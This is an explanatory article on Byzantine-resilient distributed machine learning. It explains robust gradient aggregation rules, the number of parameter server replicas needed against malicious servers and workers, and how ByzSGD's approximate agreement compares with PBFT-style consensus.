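# Tolerating Byzantine parameter servers as well as Byzantine workers

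## Training with servers and workers, and what a Byzantine fault is

Byzantine-resilient distributed learning studies how a group of computers can train one machine learning model together when some of them malfunction or act maliciously. Usually, one machine, the parameter server, holds the model, and many other machines, the workers, compute how to improve it. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many ways for a server to withstand bad workers, but most of them require a completely trustworthy server. A smaller line of work drops this requirement. It began with the protocols GuanYu (2019) and ByzSGD (2020), which spread the server's job over several machines and tolerate some malicious servers as well as malicious workers.

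### One training step

A model's parameters are numbers that form a vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries. Training looks for parameters that make the loss $L(\theta)$, a measure of the model's errors, small. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient is impractical, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample of the training data, called a mini-batch. These estimates are correct on average, but each one is noisy.

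El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, the paper whose 2020 revision presents ByzSGD, describe a training step with a single server as two rounds of communication. At step $t$ the server sends its current parameters $\theta_t$ to all $n_w$ workers. Each worker $i$ computes a gradient estimate $g_t^{(i)}$ on its own mini-batch and sends it back. The server averages the estimates and updates the model:

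$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i=1}^{n_w} g_t^{(i)}$$

The number $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The server then sends out $\theta_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

Proofs about this procedure usually assume that the data are i.i.d. and that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous. I.i.d. data means that every worker draws its examples independently from the same distribution, so all honest gradients have the same expected value. Lipschitz continuity means that the distance between the gradients at any two models is at most $l$ times the distance between the models, where $l$ is the Lipschitz constant. With one server, $l$ mainly determines how large a step is safe. When several servers hold slightly different models, this bound also ensures that workers starting from nearby models compute similar gradients.

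### Byzantine faults and the adversary

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on reliable computer systems. The paper considers components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system, and pictures them as traitors among the generals of an army camped around a city. The loyal generals must agree on a plan by messenger. With only oral messages, they can do so only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

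A Byzantine fault is the most general kind of failure. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) lists it alongside crashes, omissions (a component fails to respond to some inputs) and timing faults (it responds too early or too late). A Byzantine component may do any of these things or anything else. The fault need not be malicious, and can be a temporary malfunction that corrupts a machine's memory. A worker also counts as Byzantine if it follows the protocol correctly but uses a dataset with maliciously altered labels.

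Proofs have to cover the worst case, so researchers assume that a single adversary controls all the Byzantine machines. In a typical version, used by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the adversary can read the whole training set and every gradient and model that crosses the network, and it coordinates its machines perfectly. It can make them send any message or stay silent, but it cannot change what an honest machine sends. Because machines can verify who sent a message, it also cannot impersonate an honest machine or invent extra workers. The designer fixes in advance the largest number of workers that may be Byzantine, $f_w$, but nobody knows which workers are Byzantine.

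A single Byzantine worker can defeat plain averaging. Suppose the model has one parameter and three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which average to 1.0. A fourth worker, which is Byzantine, can reverse the update and make it five times as large by sending −23, since the average of the four numbers is then −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server computes any weighted sum of the gradients with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker that knows the other gradients can make the result equal any vector. Even without that knowledge, sending a single enormous number would wreck the model.

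### Rules that replace the average

The standard defence replaces the average with a more robust aggregation rule and leaves the rest of the training step unchanged. An aggregation rule is a function that combines $n$ vectors, up to $f$ of them malicious, into one.

The simplest aggregation rules work on each entry of the vectors separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the input vectors' values in each entry. If fewer than half of the inputs are Byzantine, each entry of the result lies between two honest values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values in each entry and averages the rest.

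Other rules compare whole vectors. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding workers can defeat a rule that picks the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One worker sends a vector so remote that it moves the mean of all the inputs far from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean, which the rule then selects. Their own rule, Krum, ignores remote vectors by scoring each input on the sum of its squared distances to only its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. It returns the input with the lowest score and needs $n > 2f + 2$. Because Krum discards every input but one, the same paper proposed averaging several selected inputs. In the form now common, Multi-Krum averages the $m$ inputs with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, but it was not proved robust until February 2026, when Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine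 Machine Learning*.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) finds the subset of $n - f$ inputs with the smallest diameter and returns its average. The diameter of a subset is the distance between its two most distant members. MDA can require a lot of computation because it checks every subset of this size, and with 25 inputs, 11 of them possibly Byzantine, there are 4,457,400. Blanchard and colleagues considered choosing a minimum-diameter subset in 2017 and rejected the approach for this reason. The computation is modest when $f$ is small.

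A model with two parameters can illustrate the median and MDA. Four honest workers send (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 4) and (4, 4), whose average is (2.5, 4). A fifth worker is Byzantine and sends (20, −20). The sorted first entries are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, with median 3, and the sorted second entries are −20, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with median 4. For MDA, the four honest vectors have a diameter of about 3.2, while any group of four that includes the Byzantine vector has a diameter above 29. MDA therefore keeps the four honest vectors and returns their average.

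If the Byzantine worker instead sends a subtler vector, (4, 5), the tightest group of four includes it and leaves out the honest vector (1, 3).

| Rule | Byzantine worker sends (20, −20) | Byzantine worker sends (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | (6, −0.8) | (2.8, 4.2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| MDA | (2.5, 4) | (3.25, 4.5) |

In the subtle case, MDA ends up further from the honest average than plain averaging does. A robust rule limits how far Byzantine workers can move the result, but it does not identify them. The limit depends on how far apart the honest gradients are. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that the distance between MDA's output and the average of the honest inputs is at most $2f/(n-f)$ times the diameter of those inputs. Here that bound is about 1.6,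 and the subtle attack caused an error of about 0.9. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee a factor below $f/(n-f)$, which is half of MDA's.

### Why the noise in honest gradients matters

A limit that depends on the scatter of the honest gradients is of little use when they scatter widely. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of the five values −0.1. That value came from an honest worker, but it has the wrong sign, so a server that follows it increases the loss. The attackers only had to move the median to the lowest honest value, which noise had already made negative.

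The early proofs exclude this situation by assumption. They require the standard deviation of the noise in an honest gradient, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule and on $n$ and $f$, to be smaller than the length of the true gradient. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists the constants, which differ greatly between rules. With 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, the formulas allow a standard deviation of up to 6.7 times the length of the true gradient under MDA, but only 0.23 times under the median and 0.15 times under Krum. With six Byzantine workers, the limits are about 0.8 for MDA, 0.27 for the median and 0.07 for Krum. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still train well, though without the guarantee.

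This condition is hardest to satisfy late in training. As the model approaches a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, while the sampling noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged this, and interpreted their theorem to mean that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, within which Byzantine workers can exploit the noise. Larger mini-batches help, but quadrupling the batch only halves the noise. Attacks that exploited this weakness soon followed. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that a few workers could defeat the defences of the time by making small, coordinated changes to many parameters, and Xie and colleagues broke both Krum and the coordinate-wise median by targeting the direction of the combined gradient.

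Later work found a better remedy than assuming that the noise is small. Farhadkhani and colleagues, who wrote that such assumptions are "often violated in practice", had each worker send its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The momentums of honest workers grow closer together as training proceeds, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass as honest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) has since proved that without momentum, Byzantine workers can turn gradient noise into a permanent error, and that momentum at the workers removes this error. Momentum does not remove the separate error that arises when honest workers hold different kinds of data. ByzSGD predates this work, and its proof assumes both i.i.d. data and a bound on the noise.

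### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

A synchronous network has a known limit on how long a message can take. According to *Garfield* (2020), a paper on software support for Byzantine-resilient training, the single-server design usually relies on such a limit for both the workers' computing time and their replies. The server can then treat a missing gradient as a fault. Blanchard and colleagues replace it with zero.

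An asynchronous network has no limit on message delay, so a silent worker may be Byzantine or just slow, and a server that waited for every worker could wait forever. The server therefore waits only for a quorum of $q_w$ gradients. The quorum can be at most $n_w - f_w$, since all $f_w$ Byzantine workers might stay silent. In ByzSGD it must also be at least $2f_w + 1$, so that honest gradients outnumber Byzantine ones even if every Byzantine gradient arrives early. Both conditions can hold only if $n_w \geq 3f_w + 1$. For instance, with ten workers, up to three of them Byzantine, the server proceeds after seven gradients, three of which may be Byzantine while three honest ones are still in transit.

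*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies asynchronous training with a server that applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and immediately sends that worker the updated model. Fast workers never wait for slow ones, but many gradients come from models that are already several updates old. Asynchrony also lets a malicious worker flood the server with far more gradients than anyone else sends. Otsuka and colleagues counter this by giving less and less weight to repeated gradients from the same worker.

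GuanYu and ByzSGD instead use bulk-synchronous training, in which only gradients computed for step $t$ enter the update at step $t$. They do so even on an asynchronous network, where they wait for a quorum of messages rather than a deadline.

### The reliable server

All the aggregation rules above run on the server, and their guarantees hold only if the server runs them correctly. Blanchard and colleagues stated in a footnote that the parameter server is "assumed to be reliable", and suggested that replicating it with known techniques could remove this weak point. *AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 system for robust gradient aggregation, also relies on a trusted server, as a footnote states. Farhadkhani and colleagues made the same assumption in 2022, and the 2026 analyses by Ruan and colleagues and by Otsuka and colleagues still rely on a single server that follows the protocol. El-Mhamdi and colleagues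 objected that an attacker who controls the server can write anything into the final model without having to defeat the aggregation rule.

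## What changes when the server cannot be trusted

A Byzantine worker supplies one gradient among many, but a Byzantine server that is the only server controls the model. It can overwrite the model during training, or end training by shutting down. It can also follow the protocol until the last step and then give the user a false model. No check on the models that workers saw during training could expose this, because those models were all genuine.

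A server can also equivocate by sending different messages to recipients who should all receive the same one. If it sends each worker a different model, the workers compute gradients at different models, and the average no longer estimates the gradient at any one of them. Workers usually communicate only with the server, so they cannot directly detect this.

### Equivocation as a threat to privacy

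In federated learning, workers such as phones and hospitals keep their private data and send model updates to a server. An update can still reveal a lot about the data it was computed from, so many designs use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can get around this protection without breaking the cryptography. The server sends the normal model to one target and sends everyone else an altered model that makes their updates zero. The sum is then just the target's update. Adding more participants does not help, because their updates are also zero.

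Pasquini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Participants can sign and exchange fingerprints of the models they received, and stop if these differ. Alternatively, the random masks that hide each update can depend on the model, so that they cancel out only if everyone received the same one. Both remedies require participants to have reliable copies of each other's public keys, and neither stops a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* still lists the attack and recommends checking that all participants hold the same model.

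Replicating the server does not solve the privacy problem. In ByzSGD every worker sends its gradient to every server, so a single Byzantine server can leak it. Castro and Liskov (1999) acknowledged the same weakness in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a protocol for replicating services such as file systems. Checking that the servers hold identical models would not suit ByzSGD, because its honest servers normally hold slightly different ones.

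### How many servers are enough

Replication can protect the training itself if there are enough servers, but two are too few. Suppose the model has one parameter, and a worker receives 1.0 from one server and 9.0 from the other. Either server could be the honest one, so no rule based on these two numbers alone can always choose correctly. Averaging them to get 5.0 doesn't help, because the Byzantine server can move the average anywhere. If the worker refuses to continue when the servers disagree, one bad server can halt training. The worker needs a third server or other evidence, such as a prediction based on its own gradient.

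If a third server is honest and sends 1.2, the median of the three values is 1.2. This works in general on a synchronous network if a majority of the servers are honest ($n>2f$). Every honest reply arrives before the deadline, so the worker receives at least $n-f$ honest models and at most $f$ Byzantine ones. The honest models are therefore in the majority, and each entry of the coordinate-wise median lies between two honest values. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, state the same limit for robust aggregation of models and note that this aggregation requires each worker to contact every server at every step.

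In the Byzantine generals problem, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal because all the loyal generals have to adopt the same plan. Workers do not have to end up with the same model. Suppose two honest servers send 1.0 and 1.2 to every worker, while a Byzantine server sends 0 to one worker and 50 to another. The first worker's median is 1.0 and the second's is 1.2. The equivocation makes the workers disagree, but both medians lie within the range of the honest servers' values.

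An asynchronous network requires more servers, for the same reason that it requires more workers. A worker can wait for only $n-f$ models, and $f$ of those may be Byzantine while honest ones are still in transit. Castro and Liskov derived the resulting limit for replicated services:

$$\underbrace{(n-f)-f}_{\text{honest replies, at worst}} \;>\; \underbrace{f}_{\text{Byzantine replies}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n>3f$$

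The smallest case that tolerates a fault is $n=4$ and $f=1$. Let servers A, B and C be honest and hold 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, while D is Byzantine. The worker proceeds after three replies.

| Replies that arrive | Missing server | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | D, which stays silent | 1.1 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 50 (from D) | C, which is slow | 1.1 |
| 1.1, 1.3, 50 (from D) | A, which is slow | 1.3 |
| 1.0, 1.1, −50 (from D) | C, which is slow | 1.0 |

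The median stays between 1.0 and 1.3 in every case. With only three servers, the worker would have to proceed after two replies. If those were 1.0 from A and 50 from D, it would again have two values and no way to choose between them.

Castro and Liskov warned that treating late machines as faulty is dangerous, because an attacker can delay an honest machine's messages until the others exclude it. This is usually easier than taking control of the machine. A design that uses a deadline to avoid the extra server is exposed to this attack. With three servers, one of them Byzantine, delaying an honest server leaves a worker with one honest reply and one Byzantine reply. The one-half limit therefore depends on the network meeting its deadline even under attack.

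These limits are minimums for a single round of aggregation, and a complete protocol may need more. ByzSGD requires $n_{ps}\geq 3f_{ps}+2$, so it needs five servers to tolerate one Byzantine server. The extra honest server helps ByzSGD's medians bring the honest servers' models closer together.

### Equivocating workers and collusion

Replicating the server also gives Byzantine workers a new way to attack, because they can send each server a different gradient in the same step. Suppose two honest servers both hold the value 5.0 and use a learning rate of 0.1. Two honest workers send gradients of 0.8 and 1.2 to both servers. A Byzantine worker sends −10 to the first server and 10 to the second.

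The first server's median is 0.8, so it moves to 4.92, while the second's is 1.2, so it moves to 4.88. Either update would be acceptable with a single server, but the two models now differ by 0.04. If the gap grew by that much at every step, they would differ by 4 after 100 steps. Robust aggregation at each server does not stop this drift, which can arise even without an attacker because honest servers on an asynchronous network may combine different quorums of gradients.

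Byzantine servers and workers can also help each other. A Byzantine server receives the honest gradients and can pass them to Byzantine workers, which can then craft gradients that exploit the noise. The server can also try to push the honest workers' models apart. This makes their gradients more scattered, which lets the Byzantine workers shift the aggregated result further. They can use this to increase the drift between the honest servers, which lets the Byzantine server push the workers' models even further apart.

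ByzSGD's proof has to control this feedback because it assumes that one adversary runs all the Byzantine machines. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $l$ to show that the greatest distance between honest gradients is at most $l$ times a measure of the spread of the honest servers' models, plus a term for sampling noise. Bringing the servers' models back together therefore also limits what colluding workers can do. Collusion does not change the number of machines the protocol needs, because it compares workers only with workers and servers only with servers.

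### Servers that fail together

All these limits are stated for a given $f$, but whether a particular $f$ is realistic depends on how the servers might fail. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each of four servers during a training run. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of capturing at least two, and so exceeding $f=1$, is about 1.4%. Now suppose all four servers share an administrator password, and breaking into any one reveals it. The attacker's chance of capturing all four is then about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single server, so replication has made the system less secure.

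Castro and Liskov assumed that replicas fail independently. For this to hold under malicious attack, they wrote, each replica should run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, and have its own root password and administrator. They suggested that separate teams could write the different implementations. A 2020 blog post about their protocol, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, points out that this helps only partly, because programmers often make similar mistakes.

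Renting the servers from different cloud companies is not enough either if one developer keeps administrative control of them all. As Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, an attacker who steals that developer's credentials can control every server. The best practical arrangement they describe is for separate organisations to run the servers, on different clouds and different hardware. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) likewise defines a distributed-trust system as one in which no single administrator controls more than one party.

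This arrangement is slow and expensive to set up. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta initially needed months to bring each new advertiser into a system that split a computation between the two companies. Kaviani, Tan and colleagues identify the same obstacle in *Flock* (2024), because a company that runs an application counts as one party, however many servers it owns. Dauterman and colleagues suggest letting users audit the servers instead, with secure hardware that proves which code each one runs. Their method would not catch a bug in that code, and several servers might share a vulnerable hardware design because there are few manufacturers to choose from.

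El-Mhamdi and colleagues motivate ByzSGD with the example of a hospital or bank that trains a model across its branches. If one IT department administers all the branches' servers, a single stolen password could defeat the protocol. The experiments do not address this risk, because the researchers ran copies of the same software on similar machines in one research network and chose which ones would misbehave.

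The proofs assume that a Byzantine machine can affect an honest one only by sending it messages. The standard design of TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning framework, violates this assumption because machines share a single description of the computation, which a Byzantine machine can use to alter an honest machine's memory. *Garfield* gives each machine a separate copy, as did the 2019 system of El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis. Without separate copies, one Byzantine machine could corrupt all the others, whatever aggregation rule they used.

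### Reading out the final model

At the end of training, the user has several models and does not know which servers are honest. If one of four servers is Byzantine, a user who downloads a model from a randomly chosen server has a one-in-four chance of receiving a false one.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, honest replicas give identical answers. A client accepts any answer it receives from $f+1$ different replicas, because at least one of them must be honest. This method does not work directly with ByzSGD, because its honest servers may all hold slightly different models.

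The user should instead collect models from the same training step and take their coordinate-wise median, as a worker does. On an asynchronous network with $n>3f$, the user can wait for $n-f$ models, and each parameter of the median will lie within the range of the honest models' values for that parameter. The user must compute this median on a machine they trust. If a single download site computed it for everyone, whoever controlled that site could replace the result.

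The median may not equal any one server's model, so its quality depends on how close the honest models are. If $\bar\theta$ is the median and $\theta^{(i)}$ is the model on any honest server, Lipschitz continuity gives

$$\|\nabla L(\bar\theta)\| \;\leq\; \|\nabla L(\theta^{(i)})\| + l\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^{(i)}\|.$$

The left side measures how far the median is from a point where the loss is flat. It is small if training has brought the honest server close to such a point and the honest models are close together. If a user collects the models while they are still far apart, it is not guaranteed to be small.

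The servers could also run an agreement protocol once, at the end, to agree on a single final model. A user could then download it from any server and check its fingerprint against $f+1$ matching fingerprints from different servers. This would make distribution easier, but the protocol would need its own assumptions about the network.

### What the guarantee covers

ByzSGD's main theorem concerns convergence. Under its assumptions, every honest server $i$ satisfies

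$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\nabla L(\theta_t^{(i)})\|=0.$$

The gradient of the loss shrinks to zero, so the honest servers approach points where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. This is a common standard for training neural networks, but it does not guarantee the lowest possible loss or any particular accuracy. The limit also does not show how good the model will be after a given number of steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a weaker outcome when discussing their experiments, in which the model settles in a region around a local minimum.

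Convergence also does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a model might classify road signs correctly except when a stop sign carries a certain sticker. If the training images contain no such stickers, the loss $L$ does not measure this behaviour. Two models can then have the same loss and zero gradient even though only one contains the backdoor, and the theorem allows either.

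Where the loss is almost flat, Byzantine workers might exploit this freedom to push the model towards a backdoor, using the noise in the honest gradients to hide their influence. The theorem limits their effect on convergence, but not on how the model behaves with inputs outside the training distribution.

Replication also cannot correct bad training data. Castro and Liskov noted that a faulty client with write access to a shared file can fill it with garbage, which honest replicas will then store. Similarly, if someone has planted backdoor examples in the dataset that all the honest workers draw from, those examples are part of the loss that training reduces. The honest workers and servers may then learn the backdoor by following the protocol correctly.

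## Whether the server replicas must hold identical models

State machine replication was a standard way to replace one trusted machine with several long before anyone replicated a parameter server. It keeps the honest replicas identical by making them agree on every update and on the order of the updates. GuanYu and ByzSGD avoid it and let honest servers hold slightly different models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that Byzantine-resilient training is "easier than consensus", the problem of getting machines to agree on exactly one value. They are right formally, but their claim that consensus would add too much overhead is harder to defend.

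### State machine replication

A state machine is a program whose next state depends only on its current state and the next command. Castro and Liskov require replicas of such a program to start in the same state and to be deterministic, meaning that the same command in the same state always has the same result. Replicas that meet both requirements remain identical if they execute the same commands in the same order.

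In training, the state is the model $\theta_t$, together with anything else the server remembers. The command for step $t$ names a set $S_t$ of workers whose gradients the servers will use. Every honest server then computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, F\big(\{g_t^{(i)} : i \in S_t\}\big),$$

where $F$ is the aggregation rule. Because all of them have the same $\theta_t$ and use the same gradients, they all obtain the same $\theta_{t+1}$.

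State machine replication makes the group of servers behave like one reliable server, so any single-server defence works unchanged and its proof still holds. This includes defences that depend on the server's memory, such as giving less weight to a worker that has already sent many gradients. *AGGREGATHOR* mentions state machine replication as one way to build the trusted server it relies on. Replication also stops the servers' models from drifting apart when a worker sends different gradients to different servers, because the servers agree on which gradient to use and then all apply it.

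Early papers on Byzantine workers rejected state machine replication. Blanchard and colleagues thought it would require the machines to agree either on a sample of data or on how to update the parameters, and considered neither realistic. *AGGREGATHOR* points out that making workers agree on a single gradient would waste the work of computing the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis added that replicated workers need the same batch of data, which is a problem when the data are private. These are good reasons not to replicate the workers, but they do not apply if only the servers form the state machine. The workers are then its clients, and the aggregation rule handles their bad gradients as usual.

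### One training step under PBFT

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually shortened to PBFT, shows how the servers can reach agreement. Suppose there are four servers, one of them possibly Byzantine, and ten workers, up to three of them Byzantine. One server is the primary, which makes proposals, and the other three are backups. Adapted to training, one step works as follows:

1. Each worker signs its gradient and sends it to all four servers.
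2. When the primary has seven gradients, it sends the backups a "pre-prepare" message with the step number and a hash of each gradient. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding two files with the same hash is practically impossible.
3. A backup accepts this list if the signatures and hashes are correct and it has not accepted a different list for the same step. It then sends a "prepare" message to every other server.
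4. Once a server has the list, the gradients themselves and matching prepare messages from two backups ($2f$ in general), it sends a "commit" message to every other server.
5. Once a server has three matching commit messages ($2f+1$ in general), counting its own, it combines the seven gradients and updates its model.
6. A worker accepts the new model when two servers ($f+1$ in general) report the same hash for it.

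A Byzantine primary can send different lists to different backups, but it cannot get two lists accepted in the same step. A list needs the support of three of the four servers, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of these is honest, and an honest server supports only one list per step. If the primary stalls, the backups time out and another server takes over. The commit messages ensure that enough honest servers store an accepted list, so a new primary cannot replace it with a different one.

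The primary has some power over which gradients enter the list. It can leave out three honest workers and include all three Byzantine ones. The aggregation rule has to tolerate this mix anyway, because message delays can produce it even with a single honest server.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of messages. Servers send their votes only to the current leader, which combines them into one short certificate and sends it to everyone. HotStuff also adds another voting phase, which makes replacing the leader much simpler. With $n$ servers and no faults, a round takes $2n(n-1)$ messages between servers in PBFT and $8(n-1)$ in basic HotStuff. Both take 24 messages with four servers, but with 100 servers PBFT takes 19,800 and HotStuff 792. This reduction therefore matters more for large blockchains than for a parameter server with a handful of replicas.

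### The case for letting the models differ

The argument that El-Mhamdi and colleagues make against state machine replication has four premises:

- Training has to produce a good final model, and this does not require identical copies or a fixed order of updates.
- SGD tolerates small differences between copies of the model.
- On an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement if even one machine may fail.
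- Agreeing on every update would mean frequently exchanging vectors of up to several hundred megabytes, when the network is already the bottleneck.

They conclude that the servers should be free to drift apart slightly, as long as something brings them back together.

Honest servers don't need to hold exactly the same model, because ByzSGD's convergence theorem applies to each of them separately. Keeping their models nearly equal is also a weaker requirement than consensus. If two servers hold 0.499 and 0.501, the difference of 0.002 would hardly matter in training, but if they had to agree on a single bit and each rounded its value, one would get 0 and the other 1.

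El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier work on compressed gradients and on loosely connected copies of a model to support the claim that SGD tolerates small differences between replicas. Unlike those methods, ByzSGD has to deal with an attacker who tries to widen the differences. It needs five servers to tolerate one Byzantine server, whereas PBFT needs four.

### Whether exact agreement costs too much

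ByzSGD already requires every worker to send its gradient to every server. If the servers vote on hashes, consensus adds only small messages to this traffic. A list of seven 32-byte hashes occupies 224 bytes, while ResNet-200, the largest model in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments, occupies 239.2 megabytes. Castro and Liskov also kept their voting messages small, by leaving out client requests so that large ones could be sent separately.

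Identical models can reduce traffic from servers to workers. With five servers, a worker in the asynchronous version of ByzSGD waits for four full models, totaling 957 megabytes for ResNet-200. If the honest servers held the same model, the worker could download one copy and check it against hashes from the other servers. It would need another download only if the copy failed the check. The synchronous version of ByzSGD also usually needs only one download, because its workers test the model they receive.

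Retransmitting large vectors can still delay training, because a Byzantine worker can send its gradient to only some of the servers. PBFT counts a server as ready to commit only if it has the gradient itself, so at least $f+1$ honest servers hold every gradient on an accepted list. The others can fetch it from them, but fetching 239 megabytes takes about two seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the attacker can cause this delay at every step.

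Voting with PBFT also adds three message delays between the arrival of the gradients and the update, while ByzSGD adds none at most steps. If each message takes 50 milliseconds between distant data centres, voting adds 150 milliseconds. This is negligible when a training step takes ten seconds, but it more than doubles a step of 100 milliseconds. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis argued that extra rounds add a lot of overhead because models are large. But when the votes contain only hashes, a round's length depends on network delay and hardly at all on model size.

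A version of HotStuff overlaps the votes on successive commands, which lets the system process more commands per second. Training benefits little from this because workers need the model from one step before they can compute gradients for the next, unless they risk using an update that the servers might still discard.

The published experiments do not settle whether server replicas must hold identical models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared their protocol with ordinary TensorFlow, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis compared theirs with TensorFlow and GuanYu. Neither study's baselines included replicas that vote on hashes.

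### The impossibility result and ways around it

The premise about impossibility refers to a 1985 theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. It shows that for any deterministic consensus protocol on an asynchronous network, some pattern of delays can prevent a decision forever, even if at most one machine crashes.

Yin, Malkhi and colleagues describe two ways around this. In randomised protocols, machines flip coins until their choices happen to match. These protocols work on fully asynchronous networks as long as fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. The other approach, which HotStuff takes, assumes partial synchrony, meaning that message delays stay below a known limit from some unknown time onward. Before that time, HotStuff's servers may fail to reach a decision, but they never reach conflicting ones. PBFT also relies on timing only to make progress. It assumes that delays do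 not grow faster than time indefinitely, which Castro and Liskov considered likely in any real system where network faults are eventually repaired.

ByzSGD's proof also relies on assumptions about the network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that no split between the honest servers lasts forever, and that every combination of honest models the servers might receive has at least a fixed probability $\rho > 0$ of occurring. An attacker with complete control over message timing could violate the second assumption by always delivering combinations that keep the servers' models apart.

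In practice, the protocols differ when the network is slow. PBFT may stop making progress because its primaries keep timing out, but its honest servers never accept conflicting updates. ByzSGD's machines have no timeouts and continue as soon as they receive messages from a quorum, though their models may stay further apart during the slowdown.

### Auditing and its price

Identical copies make training easier to check afterwards. If the servers record the list of gradients and the hash of the model at each step, an auditor with the gradients can repeat any step and compare the result with the recorded hash. ByzSGD's honest servers have no common hash to record because their models differ, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely.

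*UnifyFL* (2025), a system for organisations that train together, uses a private blockchain and shared file storage to ensure that all aggregators receive identical models. According to *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026), systems without a server usually do not record where updates came from or define which ones are final.

The drawback is that every server must reproduce the same result down to the last bit. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two honest servers that add the same gradients in different orders can end up with different hashes. This is a particular problem if the replicas run different software, as Castro and Liskov recommend.

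Designers can keep the replicas identical by fixing the order of operations or using whole-number arithmetic. Alternatively, one server can compute the update and the others can accept it if it is close enough to their own results. All the servers then adopt the same vector, but a Byzantine server can use the permitted margin to introduce a small error at each step.

### Systems that train by consensus

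Most recent systems that use consensus in training are for federated learning, and many of them use a blockchain. A blockchain is a log that many machines share, in which each block of records contains the hash of the previous block. The machines can also run programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* moves three single-server rules, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, to a replicated system by putting them into a smart contract that runs on secure hardware.

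*BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) has participants take turns doing the server's job. In each round, the hash of the last block determines everyone's role, and participants with more stake, a score that honest behaviour increases, are more likely to get the important roles. Most participants train the model on their own data. A few aggregators each test a sample of the resulting updates on their own data and average some from the better half. A group of verifiers then scores these averages with Krum and chooses one by a vote based on PBFT. Because the new block contains the chosen update itself, *BlockDFL* shrinks the updates by dropping more than 90% of the entries on one dataset and 85% on the other.

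In their experiments, BlockDFL preserved the model's accuracy with up to 40% malicious participants. PBFT, however, guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the voters are Byzantine. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) keeps to this limit with an example committee of seven that tolerates two Byzantine members, and recommends 20 to 100 members for real use. If a system picks its committee at random from a large population, the chance of exceeding the limit is as follows:

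| Malicious share of the population | Committee of 7 (tolerates 2) | Committee of 100 (tolerates 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 58% | 91% |

A larger committee helps when the malicious share is below a third and hurts when it is above a third. BlockDFL's stake system may keep malicious participants out of the committee, but its 40% figure is an experimental result that the voting protocol does not guarantee.

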